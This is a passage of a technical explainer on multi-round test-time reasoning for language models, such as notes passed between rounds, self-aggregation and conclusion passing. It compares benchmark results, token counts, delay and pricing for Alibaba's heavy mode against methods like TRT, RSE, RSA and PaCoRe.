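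In round five, the model sorted the matching positions from highest to lowest cost. It then used running totals to quickly calculate the total cost of temporarily switching off the first one, the first two, and so on. The program passed the official tests, and the model's solutions stayed correct through round eight.

At two attempts a round, the model had made ten attempts by the end of round five, as many as the independent attempts that failed. The extra work was in the tests and the notes. The reviewer's prompt tells the model not to solve the problem itself, but the note from round four already contained most of the solution, so extracting the lesson was a large part of finding the answer in this case. The researchers chose the example because it worked, so it shows how notes can help but not how often they do.

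### Results on programming problems

The main test used 203 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with two attempts a round for eight rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5 per cent with a single attempt to 73.9 per cent, and o3 from 57.1 to 71.9 per cent. The table shows the contributions of the notes and strategies separately from those of the tests. Its last column gives the score if the best candidate had always been chosen.

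| Model and setup | Score (%) | With perfect selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, single attempt | 63.5 | – |
| o4-mini, with strategies and notes | 66.5 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini, with self-written tests as well | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| o3, single attempt | 57.1 | – |
| o3, with strategies and notes | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| o3, with self-written tests as well | 71.9 | 75.4 |

Strategies and notes added 3.0 points for o4-mini and 4.5 for o3. The tests added another 7.4 and 10.3 points, about 70 per cent of the total gain for each model. They helped the system identify a correct program when it had one. They hardly changed how often it had one, and for o3 that figure fell.

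TRT makes sixteen attempts plus eight calls for reflection, so a single attempt is an easy baseline to beat. Recursive Self-Aggregation, a rival method that repeatedly has the model combine groups of its earlier solutions, is a harder baseline. It scored 70.4 per cent with o4-mini and 69.7 per cent with o3. TRT scored 3.5 points higher with o4-mini, or about seven of the 203 problems, and 2.2 points higher with o3, or four or five problems.

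The researchers also compared TRT's results with the baseline problem by problem:

- The baseline had solved 46 per cent of the problems, and TRT kept those solutions.
- TRT newly solved 28 per cent.
- The baseline had solved another 15 per cent, but TRT lost them during refinement.
- Neither solved the remaining 11 per cent.

TRT therefore failed on about a quarter of the problems the model could already solve. The net gain is still large, but more rounds don't simply add to the set of problems the model can solve. A system that always returns the last round's program would fail on these problems, while one that keeps earlier candidates might recover the correct solutions.

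The newly solved problems included 36 that the model had failed in all ten independent attempts. The researchers consider these out of reach for independent sampling with a practical number of attempts. But TRT used sixteen attempts, and six more independent attempts might also have solved a few of them.

### Results on AIME 2025

The TRT researchers tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on the AIME 2025 contest. They ran TRT three times with each model and compared it with a majority vote over 64 independent attempts.

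| Model | Vote over 64 attempts (%) | Three runs of TRT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7 | 100, 96.7, 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 100, 100, 96.7 |

The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The vote missed one problem with gpt-oss-120b and two with Qwen3-235B, which left almost no room for improvement. The researchers report that every run beat the vote, but the second gpt-oss-120b run only equalled it. The results are consistent with a real advantage, and the repeat runs make luck a less likely explanation, but the whole difference is one or two problems.

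Smaller models had more room to improve, as the vote scored 90.0 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 86.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The researchers describe TRT's scores for these models as competitive or better. Even with notes, a vote over the answers from all the rounds did consistently better than the answers from any one round.

### What the notes should contain

TRT scored higher on AIME 2025 when the notes recorded what not to do than when they recorded what had worked, so the researchers built the list around failures. A warning rules out one approach and leaves the others open, while a record of success may lead every later attempt to the same solution.

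RSE's results don't support such a clear preference, and RSE keeps both kinds of note. After each round, the model reads every attempt separately and writes two lists: one of intermediate conclusions, each with the conditions under which it is true, and one of errors, dead ends and missing checks. The model has no answer key, so it must judge each step on its own merits. A small language model then removes notes that nearly repeat others, and every attempt in the next round receives the remaining notes.

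*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* reports the following scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a small Qwen reasoning model, on two rounds of the HMMT mathematics contest. Each score is the average accuracy of the attempts in the last reasoning round.

| Notes | HMMT 2024 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 69.0 |
| Conclusions only | 73.2 | 83.3 |
| Failures only | 73.9 | 81.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 83.9 |

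Notes on failures did slightly better on one contest and notes on conclusions on the other. Using both added at most about half a point to the better score. Almost any sensible note seems to bring most of the gain. Alibaba's phrase "known conclusions" matches notes on conclusions, but "unresolved uncertainties" doesn't exactly match either kind, so its notes may well include open questions.

Variety among the notes mattered more. When the RSE researchers replaced the filtered notes with the same number of randomly chosen ones, which often repeated each other, the final score fell from 74.4 to 71.8 per cent on HMMT 2024 and from 83.9 to 82.4 per cent on HMMT 2025. This lends some support to Alibaba's view that repetition adds little, at least once the model has put its reasoning into notes.

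The two methods also differ in how much text they keep. On mathematics problems, TRT's list stayed below 1.5 per cent of the context window even after 64 rounds. For gpt-oss-120b the average was 1 per cent, or about 1,300 tokens. The list was shorter on programming problems, at around 300 tokens for o4-mini and 200 for o3. RSE kept an average of about 120 notes per problem after the first round of HMMT 2024, and the prompt containing them was about 8,000 tokens long. With RSE limited to 60 notes, accuracy after one further round was 68.9 per cent instead of 71.9 per cent. Alibaba's term "key insights" could describe either a short list like TRT's or a larger set of notes like RSE's.

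The largest categories in TRT's programming notes were performance (23 per cent), edge cases (19 per cent) and indexing errors (18 per cent). Only 6 per cent of the notes were purely about algorithms. Most notes were therefore closer to a list of bugs than to new ideas, although the AtCoder example depended on one of the rarer notes that offered a new idea.

### Do later attempts use the notes?

The first benefit Alibaba claims is that the model doesn't have to derive known conclusions again. If so, later attempts should be shorter, as they were in RSE's tests. On HMMT 2024, the average attempt fell from about 25,000 tokens in the first round to 13,800 in the second and 12,300 in the fourth.

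Shorter attempts could also mean that the model had stopped reasoning and was copying. To check this, the RSE researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, classify how the model used its notes in 150 attempts. On average, the model avoided a recorded error 2.2 times per attempt, verified a note 2.0 times and used one as a shortcut 1.5 times. It ignored, misused or refused a note a combined 0.9 times.

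One of their examples shows how a shortcut works. The problem asks for the number of certain triples of permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. A note from an earlier round recorded that 26 of these permutations return the items to their original order when applied twice. The next attempt confirmed this total by adding 1, 10 and 15, the counts for the three types of such permutation. It still did part of the derivation, but with a quick check instead of a search.

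RSE's prompt calls for this check by instructing the model to treat earlier conclusions as hypotheses and never to use a number from the notes without deriving it independently. The caution is reasonable, since Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a validator, judged only 81 to 84 per cent of the notes to be correct. It also limits the saving, because the model still has to do some work to check each conclusion it reuses.

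The evidence that models can tell when they need to change course is weaker. In TRT, the model switched strategy after 82 per cent of failures and 74 per cent of successes, although it never saw the official result. The researchers take this as a sign that the model senses its progress, but the sign is faint because the model usually switched in either case.

### Why combining partial results can help

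Suppose that a solution needs L separate conclusions and that each attempt finds any one of them with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt working alone succeeds only if it finds all L, which has probability p^L. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^L)^N.

If the attempts can pass on what they find, each conclusion only has to turn up once somewhere. The chance of collecting them all is

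(1 − (1 − p)^N)^L.

*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* derives both formulas. If a problem has four necessary conclusions and each is found in 30 per cent of attempts, sixteen attempts produce a full solution 12 per cent of the time when they are independent and 99 per cent of the time when they share conclusions.

The gains are smaller on real problems than the formula predicts, because it assumes that every note is correct, that notes never distract the model and that the model finds the conclusions independently. The formula also supports sharing conclusions more than it supports working in rounds. If the conclusions were independent, the model could make all sixteen attempts in parallel, read them once and combine the conclusions. Several rounds become necessary when the model can't reach one conclusion until it has another. In the AtCoder problem, for instance, the model had to see that matching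 positions matter before it could work out how many to switch off.

### More attempts or more rounds

The TRT results give some support to Alibaba's decision to limit N, since more attempts per round didn't raise the ceiling. RSE benefited from more attempts, but with diminishing returns. Going from 16 to 32 attempts per round raised accuracy on HMMT 2024 from 71.5 to 74.4 per cent, and going to 64 raised it only to 74.6. On HMMT 2025 the scores were 81.7, 83.9 and 85.5. Because the number of rounds stayed the same, each step also doubled the total number of attempts, so these tests don't show how best to divide a fixed budget between attempts and rounds, which is the choice Alibaba describes.

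### Passing on solutions as well as notes

TRT uses the model's earlier program as well as its notes. The model did consistently better when it edited that program using the notes than when it started afresh from them. Editing preserves parts that already work, such as the code that reads the input. A loop that passed on only distilled notes would lose this advantage. Alibaba doesn't say whether its model also sees an earlier answer.

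Passing on the earlier answers in full worked less well than TRT in a test by the TRT researchers. They used a variant of Markovian Thinking that adds each previous answer to the prompt without extracting anything from it. With a context of 32,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near the baseline. With 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, it levelled off at about 93 per cent, while TRT reached 100. The researchers believe that the accumulated text diluted the useful information. The result fits Alibaba's argument against raw trajectories, though the gap is again only two problems out of 30.

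*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a loop in which the model keeps no notes. In each round, the model receives the question and its latest solution, writes a new solution, and discards the old one. Later solutions still tend to be better than earlier ones, so some of the benefit of working in rounds may come from starting with a draft.

### Where a gain like Qwen's could come from

In TRT's programming results, most of the improvement came from choosing better among programs the model had already written. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has a code interpreter, so it could test its programs as TRT does, although Alibaba doesn't say that heavy mode does this. Such tests can't explain the gain Alibaba reports on GPQA, where the answers are multiple-choice options. Alibaba's baseline also includes an aggregation step, so its score already reflects some of the benefit of selection. TRT's gains of 10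 to 15 points are measured against a single attempt, so they don't show how much heavy mode could gain over that baseline.

*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* makes a closer comparison, between the last round of RSE and a vote over 128 independent attempts. RSE also makes 128 attempts, in four rounds of 32. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, RSE scored 72.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 70.7 for the vote, and 68.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench v6, against 64.6. These leads are about as large as those Alibaba reports, and the model had no test results to learn from, so notes could plausibly produce a gain of that size without any outside check. But this smaller model started from 69 per cent on GPQA, well below Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so it had more errors left to correct.

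RSE also outscored stronger ways of combining attempts, such as Deep Think with Confidence, the filtering method described in the previous section. That method scored 69.7 per cent on HMMT 2024 and 80.5 per cent on HMMT 2025 with 512 attempts. RSE scored 74.4 and 83.9 per cent. RSE's gain is therefore unlikely to come only from counting the same answers better.

Part of RSE's advantage comes from shorter attempts. The RSE researchers cut off each attempt at 38,000 tokens, and many first-round attempts reached that limit before giving an answer. From the second round on, attempts were shorter and this problem largely disappeared. Accuracy on hard problems still rose when the researchers counted only attempts that finished, so the notes did more than save space. Heavy mode would gain from shorter reasoning alone if Qwen3-Max-Thinking's trajectories often hit a similar limit, but this part of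 RSE's advantage would not carry over if they rarely did.

To isolate the effect of experience extraction, Alibaba would need to run the same loop with the same number of tokens, but remove the notes and keep the previous answer. If that version did just as well, the gain would come from revising a draft, and the notes would matter only for the space they save.

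## Why pass on short notes: context space, tokens and delay

Alibaba's main argument for distilled notes is that they save context space, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't define the "context efficiency" it claims for them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which presents a system that learns how to assemble a model's context, uses the term to mean better performance with fewer context tokens. When a model reasons in rounds, this means how much each token it reads about earlier rounds improves the next one.

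A short text leaves more of the context window free for new reasoning. Models may also make better use of a short text, because they tend to overlook relevant details in very long prompts.

The notes shorten every later prompt, but they don't necessarily reduce total token use. In Alibaba's loop, the model itself has to go through the trajectories to produce the notes, which requires an extra call that may read everything once.

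### Four things a round can hand on

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that illustrates the choices about what to pass on. The task is to find the sum of the positive divisors of 9! that end in 1. Since 9! = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7, and a number ending in 1 is not divisible by 2 or 5, the only candidates are the ten divisors of 3⁴ × 7. Three of them end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), so the answer is 103.

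The table compares what a round could pass on after four attempts at a hard problem. The sizes are assumptions, with 30,000 tokens for a trajectory and 2,000 each for a finished solution and for one set of notes on all four attempts.

| Hand-over | What it preserves | What it loses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories | Every step, including failed approaches and doubts | Nothing, until the window is full | 120,000 |
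| Finished solutions without the reasoning | The argument for each answer | Most failed approaches and checks | 8,000 |
| Final answers alone | How the attempts split | All the reasons | Under 100 |
| Distilled notes | Whatever the model judged useful, from any part of any attempt | Whatever the model left out | 2,000 |

In the divisor problem, a small Qwen model wrote four solutions, only one of which correctly ruled out even numbers. Given all four, the model used that step in a new solution. A list of final answers would have left the step out, while a one-line note could have kept it, but only if the model writing the notes had identified the step as important.

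A finished solution normally presents only the route that worked, so in the next round the model can't see which other routes it tried and abandoned. Notes can record those failures, as well as disagreements between attempts. But once the system drops the trajectories, the model can't look up details that the notes omit.

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) directly compared passing on notes with passing on finished solutions. Its method, Parallel-Distill-Refine, ran 16, then 8, then 4 attempts before a final one. Between rounds it passed on either a summary of all the attempts or the two solutions the model graded highest. The summary was meant to list agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open subgoals, which makes it closer to Alibaba's "unresolved uncertainties" than other methods' lists of mistakes are.

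With OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2025, passing on a summary of every attempt scored 5.6 to 10.2 points higher than passing on two selected solutions, depending on how long the model could think. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same contest, the summary scored between 5.0 points lower and 2.7 points higher. On AIME 2024, the two methods scored within two points of each other for both models. Summaries seem to help most when the model is good at writing them, though part of o3-mini's gain may come from the summary's wider coverage.

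### PaCoRe: passing on conclusions

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Parallel Coordinated Reasoning, a method from January 2026 by the Chinese company StepFun and two universities in Beijing. When a round ends, the system keeps only the conclusion that the model writes after its reasoning in each trajectory. This takes no written summary or model call, because a program can find where the conclusion starts. On a programming problem, the conclusion contains the code, so the message passed to the next round is closer to a finished solution than to a bare answer.

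The next round takes the question and all these messages as input. The last round runs a single trajectory, whose conclusion is the system's answer. Hu and colleagues tested three settings with an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models.

| Setting | Trajectories per round | HMMT 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Tokens per HMMT problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
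| Starting model, single attempt | 1 | 75.4 | 70.6 | 48,000 |
| Low | 4, then 1 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 243,000 |
| Medium | 16, then 1 | 92.9 | 76.7 | 869,000 |
| High | 32, then 4, then 1 | 94.5 | 78.2 | 1,796,000 |

Most of the gain on HMMT came from the setting that used the fewest tokens. Going from the medium setting to the high one doubled the tokens and added 1.6 points. Majority voting levelled off much lower, at 85.9 per cent with 16 attempts and 84.7 per cent with 256 attempts, which took 12.4 million tokens.

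However, the vote used the starting model, while PaCoRe used a version trained further to combine messages. Without that training, the model gained nothing on LiveCodeBench from reading other attempts, because it ignored them and solved the problem from scratch. Hu and colleagues call this "reasoning solipsism". They trained the model on sets of 16 to 24 messages. For mathematics, they kept only problems where fewer than 9 in 24 messages were right on average, so that copying the most common answer would usually fail. As training went on, the model more often reached a right answer even when every message it had read was wrong.

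Hu and colleagues also tried passing on full trajectories. Accuracy fell as computation increased, and the context window set a hard limit. This is some of the most direct evidence for Alibaba's claim about raw trajectories. But PaCoRe was trained with short messages, so the unfamiliar input format may explain part of the decline.

The experiments give less support to Alibaba's decision to limit N. With the same number of trajectories, running them side by side and combining them once worked much better than running them one after another. The sequential runs had only one trajectory per round, so this result may not apply to a mixture such as four rounds of eight.

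### Recursive Self-Aggregation: whole solutions in small groups

Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), which the previous section mentioned as a rival of Test-time Recursive Thinking, passes on whole solutions with their reasoning. It avoids overfilling the window by showing each new attempt only a few of them. In the main tests of Venkatraman and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the question.
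2. The system draws four of the 16 at random, and the model reads them and writes an improved solution. It repeats this with fresh draws until there are 16 new solutions.
3. The new solutions replace the old ones, and step 2 starts again, for ten rounds of merging in all.
4. The system picks one of the last 16 at random as its answer. A vote would also work, but a random pick shows how good the solutions are without help from selection.

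The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model without separate reasoning training. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote over 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Refining one solution ten times | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
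| Merging four solutions once | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| RSA | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

RSA's lead over a single merge shows that repetition helped. Its lead over refining one solution shows that having several solutions to draw on also helped. On the multiple-choice questions, a plain vote did slightly better than RSA.

So rounds can also help without notes. But RSA ran into the problem that Alibaba describes. Showing the model two solutions instead of one brought the largest gain, and showing it more than three added little on most tasks, possibly because the model could no longer attend to everything in so long a prompt. The solutions were short, at most 8,192 tokens each, so four of them take up to about 33,000 tokens, roughly as much as one trajectory from a model that reasons at length.

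RSA's most striking result used condensed reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule, RSA raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent. That was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. Google's interface doesn't show the model's full reasoning, so Venkatraman and colleagues had the model summarise its reasoning with each answer, and RSA passed on those summaries.

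Random groups also keep the prompts different. Venkatraman and colleagues contrast this with Parallel-Distill-Refine, where all the attempts in a round can read the same summary. Alibaba's description suggests one shared set of notes, which takes less compute to produce but gives every attempt in the round the same starting point.

### Memories across questions, and distillation into weights

Notes on one question are useful only until the model has answered it. Other systems keep notes from one question to the next, and they are easy to confuse with Alibaba's method because they are described in similar terms.

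ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is one of these, built for agents that browse websites and fix software. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes a few general lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. Before a new task, the system searches for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank, which stores distilled lessons, with Synapse, which stores raw trajectories. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 40.5 per cent of tasks with no memory, 42.1 per cent with Synapse and 48.8 per cent with ReasoningBank. The ranking was the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Distilled text has an advantage when a lesson must apply to a different task, because it leaves out the details of the old one.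 It may not have that advantage when the model returns to the same question. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so the length of the text isn't the only difference between the two memories.

The two kinds of memory can work together. In a further test, the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 51.8 per cent.

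*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes carrying lessons across questions, but argues against making them short. Its method, ACE, keeps a long "playbook" of separate entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the model. ACE adds and edits entries individually instead of having a model rewrite the whole text.

Their reason is a failure they observed in an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model scored with no memory. This is a single case, and a memory for many tasks needs more detail than notes on one. Still, Alibaba's loop could fail in the same way if it rewrites the notes from scratch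 each round, which Alibaba does not specify in its post.

A long playbook is also easier to justify than long notes on one question, because thousands of later questions can use the playbook, while the notes have to be worth their tokens and delay on that question alone.

In machine learning, "distillation" usually means training one model on the outputs of another, which changes the trained model's weights. Experience extraction, ReasoningBank and ACE don't change any weights. The two approaches can still be combined. Madaan and colleagues mention Metacognitive Reuse, a method that condenses recurring pieces of reasoning into short named procedures that can later be used as training material.

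### Total tokens and sequential tokens

Alibaba states that its method and the parallel baseline consume "roughly the same" number of tokens. Madaan and colleagues define two counts that a statement like this could refer to:

total tokens = tokens read + tokens written, summed over all calls

sequential tokens = the same sum, but only over the chain of calls that leads to the final answer.

The total number of tokens is a rough measure of computation, and the number generated in sequence is a rough measure of delay. The two can differ widely. PaCoRe's high setting used about 1.8 million tokens per HMMT problem, but its longest chain was three trajectories of around 50,000 tokens each. Madaan and colleagues found two methods that both reached about 90 per cent on AIME 2024 with 442,000 tokens in total, but one generated all of them in sequence and the other only 172,000.

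Published comparisons don't agree on what to count:

- *BOSS* (2026), a method for choosing when to stop sampling, sets a strict budget for each question that includes every token read and written, even in attempts that don't supply the answer.
- PaCoRe's totals cover only the trajectories, so they leave out the messages that the model reads.
- Venkatraman and colleagues matched RSA with a vote by the number of solutions written. But each merging call reads four solutions and writes one, so RSA reads roughly four times as many tokens as it writes, while the vote reads little besides the question.
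- Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, matched their mathematics tests by the number of attempts, with 64 rounds of one attempt against 64 independent attempts. The last of those rounds has to wait for the other 63.

Counting the tokens spent on writing feedback can reverse a conclusion about whether a method uses more tokens than its baseline. *DENSE* (2026) tested a way of turning an agent's past attempts into written feedback for its next one. The method had the highest success rate with all four models tested, but it also used more tokens than the baseline with all four when the count included writing the feedback. That overhead didn't appear when the count covered only the agent's own run.

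### A worked example

Alibaba published none of the relevant figures, so this section assumes that each trajectory is 30,000 tokens long, the context window holds 256,000 tokens, and the notes take up 2,000. The trajectory length is realistic for hard problems. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an older and smaller Alibaba model, averaged between 21,000 and 46,000 tokens on hard mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. The assumed notes are somewhat longer than the notes in Test-time Recursive Thinking, which averaged about 1,300 tokens for gpt-oss-120b.

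Eight raw trajectories take up 240,000 tokens and leave only 16,000 in the window, about half of what the model needs for another attempt. With three rounds of four attempts each, passing on full trajectories would therefore fail in the third round, when the model would have eight to read. Notes take up only 2,000 tokens and leave 254,000 for each new attempt.

The context window also limits the extraction step, which writes the notes. If the model reads all the trajectories of a round together, it can fit eight but not nine, so a small N keeps this step within the window. Reading the trajectories one by one, as Recycling Search Experience does, removes this limit, but then the model can't compare them while it writes.

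Twelve parallel attempts and three rounds of four both produce 12 trajectories, or 360,000 tokens. The second plan also requires a set of notes after each of the first two rounds, which brings its total to 364,000. By this count, it uses about 1 per cent more tokens.

The longest chain is another matter. In the parallel plan it is a single trajectory of 30,000 tokens. In the other plan, each round has to wait for the notes from the one before:

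30,000 + 2,000 + 30,000 + 2,000 + 30,000 = 94,000.

If the model writes at a constant speed, the rounds take about three times as long.

The rest of the difference comes from the tokens the model reads. To write the first notes, it reads four trajectories, or 120,000 tokens. To update them, it reads four more and the old notes, or 122,000. Each of the eight attempts in rounds two and three also requires reading 2,000 tokens of notes, which adds 16,000. In all, the model reads 258,000 tokens besides the question, which brings the total for the rounds to 622,000. In the parallel plan, it reads only the question, so the total stays at about 360,000.

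Both plans still need a way to choose one answer. A vote adds almost no delay to either. Having the model write the final answer would add a similar delay to both, but it couldn't read all 12 trajectories in full, because 360,000 tokens don't fit in the context window, so it would have to work from the finished solutions. After three rounds of four, it could read the last four trajectories in full.

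### What the two plans cost

VentureBeat noted that the launch prices of $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens applied only to inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. A September 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists three price levels for the January model, in yuan. The lowest Singapore rates, 8.807 for input and 44.035 for output, match the launch prices at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar. Both rates double when a request contains more than 32,000 input tokens, and they rise to two and a half times the base rate above 128,000. The higher rates apply to every token in the request, including the model's output, and reasoning is billed as output.

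The 12 parallel attempts cost 0.36 million × $6.00, or $2.16. The trajectories in the three rounds cost the same, because their prompts are short, and reading the notes adds 2 cents. The two calls that write the notes fall into the middle price level. Their 242,000 input tokens at $2.40 per million and 4,000 output tokens at $12.00 per million add 63 cents. The rounds therefore cost $2.81, which is 30 per cent more than the parallel attempts. Beijing prices are much lower, but the rounds also cost 30 per cent more there.

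This result depends on what the model reads when it writes the notes and on whether the notes shorten later attempts. The table shows how the result changes as each of these varies.

| Plan | Tokens written | Tokens read | Longest chain, tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 parallel attempts | 360,000 | Question only | 30,000 | $2.16 |
| Three rounds of four, notes from full trajectories | 364,000 | 258,000 | 94,000 | $2.81 |
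| The same, with notes from 2,000-token finished solutions | 364,000 | 34,000 | 94,000 | $2.22 |
| Notes from full trajectories, later attempts half as long | 244,000 | 198,000 | 64,000 | $1.94 |

If the model reads only finished solutions, the extra cost nearly disappears, but the model loses most of the information about failed approaches. The last row is the most favourable to Alibaba, and its assumption is close to the result in Recycling Search Experience, where notes shortened the average attempt by nearly half. The rounds then cost less than the parallel plan, although they use more tokens in total and still take about twice as long.

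Notes also cost less than the alternative Alibaba calls naive, in which the second round reads the first four trajectories in full. Each of the second round's four attempts then has a 120,000-token prompt, which doubles the price of its output, and the round costs $2.59. With notes, the round costs $1.04, including the call that writes them. Caching can reduce the price of reading the same text repeatedly, and Alibaba charges a tenth of the usual rate for cached input on models that support it. But even if reading were free, the four attempts would cost $1.44, because the long prompt would still double the output price.

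These are the prices customers pay. Alibaba runs the model on its own machines, so its cost per token depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

### What "roughly the same token consumption" could mean

Alibaba Cloud doesn't say whether it counted only the tokens written or also the tokens read. The example's two plans write almost exactly the same number of tokens, but with reading included, three rounds of four attempts use 73 per cent more than 12 parallel attempts. A fair baseline would then need nearly 21 parallel attempts. Alibaba Cloud's baseline could have been larger than the example's, so its totals may match even with reading included.

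How much this matters depends on the baseline's N. If the vote has already settled by 12 attempts, nine more would hardly affect the comparison.

Counting every token equally is also a poor guide to cost. A model can read many tokens at once, but it writes them one at a time. In Singapore, Alibaba charges five times as much per token for writing as for reading. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that use the command line, prices writing at less than twice as much as reading for one model and almost seven times as much for another. The same two plans can therefore differ by 1 per cent in tokens written, 73 per cent in total tokens and 30 per cent in price.

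### Delay on real hardware

To measure delay, *Mid-Harness* adds up the longest output in each parallel stage, because a stage ends only when its slowest call does. By this measure, the relative gap between the plans shrinks when trajectories vary in length. If one of the 12 trajectories runs to 60,000 tokens, the parallel plan takes the time needed to generate 60,000 tokens and the three rounds take the time for 124,000, about twice as long instead of three times.

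The example also assumes that all 12 parallel attempts run at full speed. *CoRefine* (2026) measured wall-clock time for a method in which a small controller uses the model's confidence to decide whether to refine an answer. The method needed 2.7 passes on average, and the paper reported a 63 per cent speed-up over a majority vote among 20 attempts. In one test on AIME 2024 the saving was smaller. The method took 10.4 hours and reached 90.0 per cent accuracy, while the majority vote took 11.9 hours and reached 90.6 per cent. Refining in sequence was faster there because it generated fewer tokens and the 20 attempts had to share the same machines.

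Heavy mode used about as many tokens as its baseline, so it wouldn't get that advantage. On fully loaded hardware, both would keep the machines busy for a similar time. On a system with spare capacity, a user waiting for one answer would notice the delay from heavy mode's longer chain of rounds.

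## What happens when a round passes on a mistake

Experience extraction is supposed to let the model skip "known conclusions", but this saves work only if those conclusions are right. Alibaba mentions no outside check, so the model has to judge its own conclusions before writing them down. In Recycling Search Experience, another model graded 81 to 84 per cent of the notes as correct. If each note has an 82 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of ten contains at least one error 86 per cent of the time. The paper's method still raised accuracy, so a false note doesn't always spoil a round, and the damage depends on whether later attempts catch it.

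### A false lemma in the notes

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers n from 1 to 41 make n² + n + 41 a prime number. The answer is 39, because every n from 1 to 39 does, but 40 gives 1,681 (41 × 41) and 41 gives 1,763 (41 × 43).

In a first round of four attempts, three check the largest values and answer 39. The fourth tests the first twenty values, finds only primes, concludes that the formula always gives a prime, and answers 41. A vote now would return 39. Instead, the model writes notes and records the fourth attempt's conclusion as a lemma, because it is short, general and seems useful. In the second round, all four attempts read the lemma, skip the checking and answer 41.

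The four answers match because they share the same mistake, whereas independent attempts would probably have kept disagreeing. For this to happen, the model had to accept a lemma that three of its own attempts contradicted, and the later attempts had to rely on it.

### How strongly wrong drafts mislead later attempts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how mistakes in a model's context affect its answers. They gave 11 models problems with one or two wrong solutions each, and told the models to verify each solution before writing a new one. They used only problems that strong open-weight models solved some of the time. The table shows the accuracy of five models on 21 such problems from the HMMT 2025 mathematics contest.

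| Model | No draft (%) | One wrong draft (%) | Two wrong drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but the drafts came from weaker open-weight models, and the strongest models may have spotted those errors more easily than they would their own. Qwen3-32B lost more on GPQA, where one wrong draft cut its accuracy from 57.6 to 34.2 per cent and two cut it to 23.3. The test is also harsher than a normal round because it uses only wrong drafts, whereas correct drafts generally helped.

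In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count how many changes turn one solution into another. Solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. The models reused part of the faulty structure even though they were trying to produce something new.

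Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. When the models correctly rejected the draft themselves, Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20b stayed far below its normal accuracy. The same effect is a risk for any list of mistakes that repeats the rejected answers, as Test-time Recursive Thinking's list does. That method still scored well, perhaps because one line about an error carries less of the faulty reasoning than a full solution.

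Another of their tests supports this explanation. Before the final attempt, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the wrong draft, then used it to filter the draft, keeping only the steps it judged correct and useful. On the HMMT problems, this raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 48.5 to 59.2 per cent, close to its score with no draft, and Nemotron-32B's from 65.5 to 92.0, well above its 80.4 with no draft. For gpt-oss-20b, filtering recovered only about two-thirds of the loss. Experience extraction filters in a similar way, so distilled notes are probably safer to pass on than complete wrong solutions, at least for a model that judges the steps well.

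### Parallel-Distill-Refine

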